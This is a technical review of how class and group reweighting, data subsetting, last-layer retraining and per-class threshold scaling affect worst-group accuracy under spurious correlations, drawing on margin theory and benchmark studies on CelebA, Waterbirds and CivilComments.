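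### Why weights fade on separable data

Training data are separable if some available classifier gets every example right. Suppose 900 examples of a common class all lie at −1 and 100 examples of a rare class all lie at +1. The classifier's score for "rare" is s·(x − b), with slope s and threshold b. When an example's score is far on the correct side, by a margin m, its logistic loss is close to e^(−m). Plain training then minimises approximately

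900 · e^(−s(1+b)) + 100 · e^(−s(1−b)).

For a given slope, the best threshold is b = log 9 / (2s) = 1.10 / s, while balanced weights put it at 0. The two thresholds are 0.55 apart at a slope of 2 and 0.055 apart at a slope of 20. A steeper slope always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the slope and the gap shrinks towards zero. In the earlier example with two overlapping bell curves, the slope settled at 2, and the weights moved the threshold by 1.10 however long training ran.

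Giving an example the weight w changes its loss from e^(−m) to e^(−(m − log w)), where m is its margin. A weight of 256 is worth 5.5 units of margin, which matters when margins are around 5 but not when they are around 500. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that, in the limit, gradient descent takes a linear classifier to the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Positive weights do not move any examples, so they do not move this boundary. But the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. If the weights still have some effect after 1,000 steps, halving that effect takes about a million steps.

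### Weights of up to 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the effect of weights also fades in real networks. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, with 17 class weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

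The differently weighted networks also made similar predictions on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings produced the same prediction for a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison slightly favours the first figure because each weighting's prediction was a majority vote of nine networks. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of weighting also faded when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

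They also simulated label shift with all ten CIFAR-10 classes by using the same class weights for test accuracy as for the training loss. Training with these weights improved accuracy early on, but the benefit faded with further training. Early stopping can therefore preserve the effect of class weights, but the size of the correction then depends on when training stops.

L2 regularisation, which penalises large network parameters, restored some of the effect of class weighting. This fits the theory, since the penalty keeps the slope from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the slope and did not restore the effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, restored some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not determine why. They object that L2 regularisation makes the strength of the class correction depend on an unrelated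 setting. The formula for label shift gives the right class weight but not the L2 penalty to use with it.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained formally why the effect of the weights fades, using gradient descent's tendency to increase margins. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that when training stops after a finite number of steps, weights can still affect generalisation by changing the margin and by bringing the training distribution closer to the test distribution.

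### Losses that keep the weights

A different loss can stop the weights from fading. Suppose the loss for a large margin is 1/m instead of e^(−m). In the example with 900 and 100 examples, plain training then minimises

(1/s) · [900 / (1+b) + 100 / (1−b)].

The classifier's slope is now only a common factor, so it doesn't affect the best threshold, which is 0.5 with plain training and 0 with balanced weights.

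Logit adjustment inside the loss has no lasting effect on separable data, because adding a constant c to a score only multiplies the loss by e^c, as a weight would. Multiplying the scores by a different factor for each class would have a lasting effect, because the ratio between the classes' margins then matters at every slope. Both methods still treat all examples of a class the same, whatever their shortcut values.

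### Two ways a perfect core feature can lose

Long training also affects how much a classifier relies on a shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks that should be easy. In these tasks, the core feature always predicts the class, and the shortcut takes two values and is independent of the core feature within each class. Linear classifiers can still rely on the shortcut, for two reasons they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

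Geometric skew comes from where the training examples lie. A classifier needs larger parameters to separate more examples by a fixed margin, probably because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. In the bird data, separating all the photographs by the birds alone would take large parameters. The parameters can be smaller if the classifier uses the background to separate the many birds on matching backgrounds and the core features to separate the few on mismatched ones. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest parameters that achieve the margin, so it uses the background.

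Nagarajan and colleagues prove a bound on this reliance. Let R be the parameter size needed for the examples with a misleading shortcut, divided by the size needed for all examples, in both cases using only core features. If the shortcut takes the values +1 and −1, its weight in the maximum-margin classifier lies between

1 − 2√R and 1/R − 1.

If R is 0.04, the shortcut's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the shortcut then reduces an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify examples whose margin was 1. If R is close to 1, the upper bound is close to 0.

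Reweighting, even by group, cannot remove a geometric skew once training has reached the maximum-margin boundary, because it leaves every example where it was. Collecting or discarding examples can remove the skew by changing which examples are nearest to the boundary.

Statistical skew comes from stopping training after a finite time. Even if the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut, the first steps of gradient descent increase the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is how often the shortcut agrees with the class. Later steps remove it very slowly. After training for a time t, the shortcut's contribution to the score, relative to the core feature's, is at most of the order of

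log(p / (1 − p)) / log t.

The numerator is the log-odds that the shortcut contributed in the earlier theory. It equals 2.94 for a shortcut that is right 95% of the time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a training set with no skew, then duplicated the examples whose shortcut agreed with the class until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication did not change the geometry, but networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the shortcut.

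Duplicating examples is equivalent to giving them larger weights, so weights can affect statistical skew. Group weights reduce p to one half, which removes the initial push towards the shortcut. Class weights leave p unchanged within each class, so they don't weaken this push if the shortcut is equally reliable in both classes.

### When discarding data beats weighting

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) shows when discarding examples improves the maximum-margin boundary. With a single input feature, this boundary lies halfway between the closest examples from the two classes. If each class follows a bell curve, the larger sample usually extends further towards the other class, which pushes the boundary towards the rare class.

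Suppose the common class has 10,000 examples from N(−4, 1) and the rare class has 100 from N(+4, 1). On average, the largest of 10,000 draws lies 3.85 above its mean, and the smallest of 100 lies 2.51 below its mean. The boundary is therefore at about 0.67 instead of 0, which raises the error on the rare class from 0.003% to 0.04%. Subsetting the common class to 100 examples brings the boundary back to around 0, but using class weights does not if training runs to the limit.

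Subsetting gives no such advantage when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The samples from both classes then reach almost to the edge of their range, so the boundary stays near the middle even when the class sizes are very unequal. Discarding data can make the boundary slightly worse.

When groups differ in size, samples from the larger groups extend further, which changes the direction of the boundary rather than its threshold. If the tails spread enough relative to the shortcut, the maximum-margin classifier uses the shortcut, and cutting all groups to the same size improves worst-group accuracy. Class subsetting would change nothing in this part of the analysis because the classes are already equal in size.

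Chaudhuri and colleagues compare subsetting with unweighted training rather than with class weights, but the comparison also applies to class weights because weighted and unweighted training have the same maximum-margin boundary. In their experiments, refitting the last layer on equal-sized groups raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. This shows that balancing groups helps, but not whether discarding examples works better than weighting them.

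### Collapse on CelebA and CivilComments

LaBonte and colleagues compared the three class-balancing methods over long training runs. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2, a pretrained image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and BERT on CivilComments, using standard hyperparameters and no early stopping. On CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

| Dataset | Larger class to smaller | Loss weights and sampling rates | Class subsetting | Best method | Its worst-group accuracy |
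|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 7.85 to 1 | Collapse | No collapse | Mixture, 3 to 1 | 77.6% |
| CelebA | 5.71 to 1 | Collapse | Helps | Subsetting | 74.1% |
| Waterbirds | 3.31 to 1 | No collapse | Harms | Mixture, 2 to 1 | 81.1% |

When classes were balanced with loss weights or changed sampling rates, worst-group accuracy on the two datasets with the most unequal classes fell during training until it was no better than without balancing. The paper shows this only as curves. An earlier paper with shorter runs, *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), reports that class-balanced sampling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 44.1% to 66.3% but lowered it on CivilComments from 63.8% to 60.2%. With the same type of network on CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues got 82.9% by tuning hyperparameters and choosing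 the stopping point with group labels.

LaBonte and colleagues think the cause is overfitting to the small group within the rare class, such as blond men in CelebA. Over 20 passes of the usual length, class-balanced sampling shows the network each blond person about 67 times and each non-blond person about 12 times. A network can memorise 1,387 blond men without learning to recognise new ones. Once it has memorised them, they add almost nothing to the loss, even with large weights.

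The collapse also fits the theory that class weights lose their effect over long training, which would return performance to the level of plain training. But Hill and colleagues found that a last layer trained for ten times the usual number of steps was still far from the maximum-margin boundary. The networks in these experiments may also have been far from that boundary, which makes memorisation a more likely cause than convergence to a common boundary.

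Balancing groups instead of classes does not prevent the collapse. Hill and colleagues saw it on CelebA and CivilComments with both group-balanced sampling and group weights, and on MultiNLI with group weights. Weights that remove the association between shortcut and class can therefore still fail if the network trains for too long.

### Landbirds on water

Class subsetting doesn't repeat rare-class examples more often than others, but it can shrink a small group in the common class. CelebA has no such group, but in Waterbirds, subsetting removes more than two thirds of the landbirds on water.

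The loss of variety in the photographs is a more likely cause of the harm than this group's smaller proportion, which is the explanation LaBonte and colleagues give. All three methods reduce the group's share equally, from 3.8% of the training set to 2.5% of the balanced set, but only subsetting reduces the number of different photographs.

Their mixture method is a compromise between subsetting and class-balanced sampling. It discards examples of the larger class until the classes reach a chosen ratio, then samples the classes equally often from what is left. At a ratio of 2 to 1, about 111 landbirds on water remain in Waterbirds, and the method samples each waterbird only twice as often as each landbird. It is equivalent to subsetting at 1 to 1 and to class-balanced sampling at the original ratio.

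The mixture did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, though on Waterbirds its 81.1% is only 1.2 points above class-balanced sampling. The comparison also favours the mixture, because its ratio was chosen as the best of several and the alternatives are special cases of it. On CelebA, the mixture did worse than subsetting but largely avoided the collapse. Sampling the full dataset at an intermediate class ratio, without the discarding step, worked less well because it only partly corrects the imbalance.

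Larger networks benefit from class balancing too, if the method suits the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues tested pretrained networks with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size with a suitable balancing method, but stayed flat or fell with an unsuitable method or no balancing. However, in nearly every run, the features of the smaller group in each class still varied more along their main direction than those of the larger group.

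### Repairing the last layer

A network can learn useful features even when trained with a poorly chosen balancing method. Hill and colleagues trained networks without balancing and with each of the three class-balancing methods, then retrained the last layer on held-out data with each of the same four options. On the datasets with unequal classes, class-balanced retraining could match the best class-balanced network even when the original network had performed poorly. On CelebA, for example, it brought a network trained with loss weights to within one standard deviation of the best result from subsetting. Retraining without class balancing gave no clear improvement on any dataset.

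Retraining the last layer works better on held-out data because the network has not already fitted them. In their 2023 experiments, LaBonte and colleagues started from networks trained with class-balanced sampling. Retraining the last layer on the same training data raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments only from 60.2% to 61.9%. Setting aside part of the training data and using it only for the last layer gave 77.9%. LaBonte and colleagues call this gain a "free lunch" because it requires no extra data or labels. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain to the weak starting point, since class-balanced sampling had already damaged the original network.

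The choice between sampling and subsetting also matters much less when only the last layer is retrained. When LaBonte and colleagues retrained that layer with balanced classes, the two methods differed by less than one point on all four datasets. *Theoretical Guarantees of Data Augmented Last Layer Retraining Methods* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2024) proves that group weighting and group subsetting have the same optimum with unlimited data.

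With limited data, Welfert and colleagues' bound on the squared error of the fitted parameters is proportional to 1/n for weighting and 1/n_min for subsetting, where n_min is the size of the smallest group. If the smallest group's share of the data is fixed, the two bounds shrink at the same rate, so they favour weighting less than they seem to. In simulations, subsetting did worse than weighting only with very small samples. On real data, they used strong regularisation, which should keep the effect of the weights from fading during training.

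| Worst-group accuracy after retraining | Plain | Group weights | Group subsetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90.9% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| CelebA | 43.3% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 90.0% | 90.1% |

On CelebA, weighting and subsetting differ by less than the standard deviation for subsetting, 3.1 points. Hill and colleagues, who used no explicit regularisation, found that group subsetting consistently beat both group weights and group-balanced sampling on CelebA. *Fairness-Enhancing Data Augmentation Methods for Worst-Group Accuracy* (Welfert, Stromberg and Sankar, 2025) extends the comparison to noisy labels, because both methods rely heavily on correct group labels.

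### What class balancing leaves unrecovered

Hill and colleagues also found that balancing the groups in the last layer still improved on class-balanced training. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues measured the remaining gap. The table shows worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer on half of the validation set.

| Dataset | No balancing | Balanced classes | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|
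| CivilComments | 57.6% | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| CelebA | 41.9% | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 64.6% | 64.7% | 70.8% |
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 92.6% | 92.4% |

Balancing the classes achieves 94% of the gain from balancing the groups on CivilComments, 71% on CelebA and 2% on MultiNLI, where the classes were already balanced. On Waterbirds it achieves the full gain, but only because the backgrounds in the validation set are evenly mixed.

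LaBonte and colleagues closed part of the gap without using group labels in training. They selected held-out examples on which the final network and an earlier version of it disagreed most, then fine-tuned the last layer on those examples with balanced classes. The selection contained more examples from the worst groups, and worst-group accuracy rose to 83.9% on CelebA and 70.7% on MultiNLI. The method still used a small set of group labels to choose hyperparameters.

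## Re-analysis of trained models: a moved threshold or less use of the shortcut

Retraining a network's last layer changes both how the network weights its features and where it puts the threshold between the classes. Moving the threshold can raise worst-group accuracy without changing how the shortcut affects the scores, as the bird example in the first section showed. Several studies have measured how much of the reported gains this explains by adjusting only the scores or thresholds of trained networks. On CelebA, moving the threshold accounts for essentially all of the gain from class reweighting, but not all of the gain from methods that use group labels.

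### An invented example with four groups

Suppose a network gives each photograph a score for "blond" and classifies it as blond when the score is above a threshold. The scores in each group are normally distributed with variance 1. The means, invented for this example, are 2 for blond women, 0.5 for blond men, −1 for non-blond women and −2 for non-blond men. Women score higher than men in both classes because the network uses gender as evidence of hair colour. The average accuracies use CelebA's group sizes, as listed by Idrissi and colleagues.

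| Group | Mean score | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 2 | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| Blond men | 0.5 | 31% | 62% | 77% |
| Non-blond women | −1 | 98% | 88% | 77% |
| Non-blond men | −2 | over 99% | 99% | 96% |
| Average accuracy | | 96.1% | 93.5% | 88.0% |

Moving the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2 doubles worst-group accuracy, from 31% to 62%, but lowers accuracy on non-blond women from 98% to 88%. The network's scores do not change, so blond women still score 1.5 higher than blond men on average. In 10,000 photographs, the network would get 26 more blond men right and about 400 more non-blond women wrong. Worst-group accuracy does not reflect this loss, because accuracy on non-blond women is still well above 62%.

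Lowering the threshold further raises accuracy on blond men and reduces it on non-blond women until both reach 77%, the highest worst-group accuracy that moving the threshold can achieve. A network that ignored gender, with mean scores of 1.25 for all blond people and −1.5 for everyone else, would reach 92% accuracy in all four groups at the best threshold.

### One scaling factor per class

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tested how much moving the threshold can raise the worst-group accuracy of real networks. They multiplied a trained network's score for each class by a constant specific to that class and predicted the class with the highest result. With two classes, this is the same as moving the threshold. They tried 401 values for each constant and kept the one that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set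 with group labels. The network needs no further training.

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this scaling, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 34.5 → 82.8 | 76.3 → 81.6 | 54.5 → 65.5 |
| Class reweighting | No | 70.6 → 82.7 | 76.1 → 79.4 | – |
| Class subsetting | No | 65.7 → 80.8 | 72.8 → 75.9 | – |
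| Group reweighting | Yes | 88.6 → 90.0 | 86.1 → 89.3 | 64.7 → 66.0 |
| GroupDRO | Yes | 88.4 → 89.7 | 88.0 → 89.1 | 67.7 → 68.8 |

On CelebA, class reweighting initially scores 36 points higher than plain training, but the difference disappears once each network uses its own best threshold. Seo and Han conclude that class reweighting gives one point on the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy that is already available with plain training. The standard deviations after scaling are 3.3 and 5.2 points, so the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points but would have detected a 36-point difference.

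Tuning the threshold for average accuracy instead leads to the same conclusion. In the paper's appendix, plain training then reaches 95.8% average and 45.0% worst-group accuracy, and class reweighting reaches 95.8% and 48.5%. (The main results give class reweighting a slightly lower average, 95.4%.) A threshold can therefore make either network perform much like the other. Group reweighting, however, reaches an average accuracy of only 93.8% at best, with 66.5% on the worst group. A network that relies less on gender should lose some average accuracy here, because gender still predicts hair colour in CelebA's test set.

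Scaling recovers 90% of the gap between plain training and GroupDRO on CelebA, 83% on CivilComments and 45% on Waterbirds, the dataset with the strongest shortcut. When every method has a tuned threshold, GroupDRO still scores higher than plain training by 6.9 points on CelebA, 7.5 on Waterbirds and 3.3 on CivilComments. Seo and Han suggest that existing methods may mostly adjust predictions instead of learning features free of the shortcut. The CelebA results support this for class reweighting, but one threshold explains much, not all, of the gain from the group methods.

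The adjustment takes little effort, but it requires group labels. With only 1% of CelebA's validation set, or about 200 photographs, scaling still raised worst-group accuracy to 79.2% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Only about two of the 200 photographs would show blond men.

### A threshold for each value of the shortcut

Most of the remainder can also be recovered after training if the threshold can depend on the shortcut. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) starts from networks trained in the standard way and large enough to fit every training example. In these networks, the scores of different groups are consistently shifted relative to each other, and the groups form fairly distinct clusters in the network's features.

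Menon, Rawat and Kumar try two corrections. One retrains the last layer, for instance after discarding examples from the largest groups. The other keeps the network unchanged and gives each value of the shortcut its own threshold, chosen on validation data. Both were competitive with methods that change the training. They also found that, with a correction, larger networks could improve performance on the worst group as well as on average.

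In the invented example, the best thresholds are 0.5 for women and −0.75 for men. With these thresholds, accuracy is 93% on both groups of women and 89% on both groups of men. The best single threshold gives a worst-group accuracy of 77%. The network's scores still depend on gender, but the two thresholds cancel that dependence in the predictions. Class weights cannot do this because they shift the scores of men and women by the same amount.

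The correction requires knowing or guessing the shortcut's value for each test example. Seo and Han trained a second network to predict this value and used its predictions to choose the scaling factors. This raised the worst-group accuracy of models trained without reweighting to 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, about the level of GroupDRO. Shortcuts are easy to learn, so the second network needed few labels. With labels for 0.1% of CelebA's training set, it predicted gender with 92.6% accuracy, and worst-group accuracy was still 88.4%.

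They also tried a version that groups validation images into 20 clusters by their features and scales each cluster separately. It reached 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds without predicting the shortcut, but it still needed group labels for validation. *Robustness Beyond Known Groups with Low-rank Adaptation* (2026) similarly finds the directions in feature space where a trained network's errors concentrate, then learns a correction to the scores within them.

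### Better features or better use of them

A method that beats plain training even after thresholds are tuned might have learned better core features, or it might only weight the same features differently. To tell these apart, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrain every network's last layer on held-out data with groups of equal size. If a method had learned better core features, it should still beat plain training after this retraining.

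Robust training mostly did not change the representations the networks learned. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with plain training and 90.6% with GroupDRO. With a new last layer on each network, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Izmailov and colleagues ran the same comparison for class reweighting and group reweighting on other image and text datasets, and no method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over plain training. *Understanding Post-Hoc Adaptation for Improving Subgroup Robustness* likewise reports that different robust training methods learn practically identical representations.

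This result counts against the idea that class reweighting makes a network better at detecting the core feature. But it can't be used to distinguish a moved threshold from less use of the shortcut, because a new last layer replaces both the threshold and the feature weights. Waterbirds is also an easy case. A ResNet-50 with no earlier training on Waterbirds reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, so most of the useful features came from pretraining.

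A high score after retraining also does not prove that the shortcut is gone. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the same procedure, including on medical images, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found it can raise worst-group accuracy while the network stays susceptible to spurious correlations.

### The cost in precision

Worst-group accuracy is a form of recall, so it doesn't count the examples a classifier wrongly puts in a class. Yang and colleagues compared it with other measures across the models in their benchmark. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also had higher accuracy on test data with equal groups. But they had lower worst-case precision, with a strong and nearly linear relationship between the two measures. The researchers consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a model could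 find more ill patients in the worst group but also raise many more false alarms.

A moved threshold would produce this pattern, as with logit adjustment on long-tailed images. In the invented example, precision for "blond" falls from 92% to 71% when the threshold drops from 1.0 to 0.2, because many more non-blond women are classified as blond. The correlation doesn't prove that the threshold moved, though. If the shortcut is informative in the test data, a classifier that stops using it loses information, which can also lower precision.

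### Checks that tell the explanations apart

In the invented example, moving only the threshold halves the gap between average and worst-group performance, even though the network uses the shortcut as much as before. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn when to call a search engine or run code, defines reliance on a shortcut by this gap. The table compares the threshold move with a real reduction in shortcut use, in which the network stops using gender and has the mean scores of 1.25 and −1.5 given earlier. An AUC between two groups is the chance that a random blond person from one scores higher than a random non-blond person from the other.

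| Measure | Original, threshold 1.0 | Same scores, threshold 0.2 | Gender ignored, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 31% | 62% | 85% |
| Average minus worst-group accuracy | 65 points | 32 points | 9 points |
| Mean score, blond women minus blond men | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| AUC, blond men against non-blond men | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AUC, blond men against non-blond women | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
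| Worst-group accuracy at the best threshold | 77% | 77% | 92% |

The simplest check needs only the accuracy on each group. With two classes, a lower threshold can only help the groups in one class and hurt those in the other, so if both classes improve, something other than the threshold has changed. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) uses this argument for its method, which raised accuracy on both classes of MetaShift when the edit was mild. The argument also applies when debiasing fails. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that try to remove a bias from a frozen model's features on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars. The best of them had 11.3% worst-group accuracy, against 38.7% with no debiasing. Overall accuracy also fell, so the method did not trade worst-group accuracy for overall accuracy. The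 check can miss a reduced use of the shortcut if the threshold is also lower, because the group accuracies can then look like the result of the threshold alone.

Score gaps within a class do not depend on the threshold, but raw gaps depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the gap, yet changes no decisions if the threshold is doubled too. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) avoid this in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* by using ranks. They take the probability that a random example from one group scores higher than a random example of the same class from outside the group, and subtract one half. The result is zero if neither tends to score higher.

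A gap can also exist when the network ignores gender. For example, blond men might have shorter hair than blond women, which would give the network less hair to judge color from. Conversely, groups can differ even when the gap is zero. In one of Borkan and colleagues' simulated cases, a group has the same mean score as everyone else but a wider spread, and none of their measures detects it. *BiasFlow* (2026), which trains networks to bring the average features of different groups together, similarly notes that equal averages do not imply equal distributions, or that the network has erased the attribute.

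**Ranking measures** show whether the scores put the classes in the right order. Borkan and colleagues compute an AUC within each group and two across groups, one for each direction of error. They compared an early and a later version of the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a public service for scoring comments. For the later version, the developers had added training comments to even out how often certain identity words appeared in toxic text. The AUC for separating harmless sentences with the word "gay" from toxic sentences without it was 0.57 in the early version and 0.84 in the later one. Moving the threshold does not change the AUC, so the scores themselves had changed.

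Yet the rank-based score gap among harmless sentences with "gay" barely moved, from 0.48 to 0.47 out of a maximum of 0.5. The classifier still gave almost all of them higher scores than other harmless sentences, but fewer of them now outranked toxic ones. An AUC can miss a consistent shift when it is too small to put examples in the wrong order. A low AUC can also occur without a shortcut, when a group is hard to classify. A single AUC over all the data can rise when a model uses the shortcut, as it did for the pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital.

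Tuning each model's threshold before comparing worst-group accuracy, as Seo and Han did, removes any advantage a model gets from a better-placed threshold. It requires group labels and enough examples of the worst group to set the threshold reliably. It also doesn't show why one model reaches a higher worst-group accuracy than another after tuning. For example, a bigger network might do better because it recognises blond hair more clearly in everyone, while still using gender as much as before.

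An untuned comparison is more informative when the training classes are balanced. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) trained one model on CelebA images. Each class had 5,000 examples, only 25 of which went against the shortcut. The paper compared this model's worst-group accuracy with that of a model trained on nearly equal groups. Unequal class sizes cannot explain a large gap between the two, although the threshold may still be badly placed for some groups.

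The most direct test of a shortcut's influence is to alter the shortcut, for example by changing how often it agrees with the class. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) resamples test images so that the classes are equally common and the shortcut agrees with the class at a chosen rate. This rules out label shift, but accuracy still depends on the threshold. In the invented example, when agreement goes from full to none, accuracy falls by 28 points at a threshold of 1.0 and by 22 points at 0.2.

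The alternative is to alter individual inputs. *Spurious Tool Use* adds a cue associated with web searches to mathematics questions and observes whether the agent searches the web instead of running code. Borkan and colleagues build their sentences about identity from templates, so the same sentence can appear with 50 different identity terms. The change in score is a better measure than the number of changed decisions, which depends on the threshold. If changing only the apparent gender of blond men raised each man's score by 1.5, it would change the decision for 53% of them at a threshold of 1.0 but for 35% at 0.2.

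Altered inputs can be unrealistic, and editing a face to change its apparent gender may also change its hair. Simple templates can also miss problems. Borkan and colleagues found more bias, and more variation between groups, in real comments than in their synthetic sentences. The test covers only the shortcuts that someone thought to alter. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) instead searches for influential features, and found that two accurate classifiers for detecting glasses relied on quite different spurious features. This search is less informative about weak classifiers, whose mistakes often come from underfitting or from confusing similar classes.
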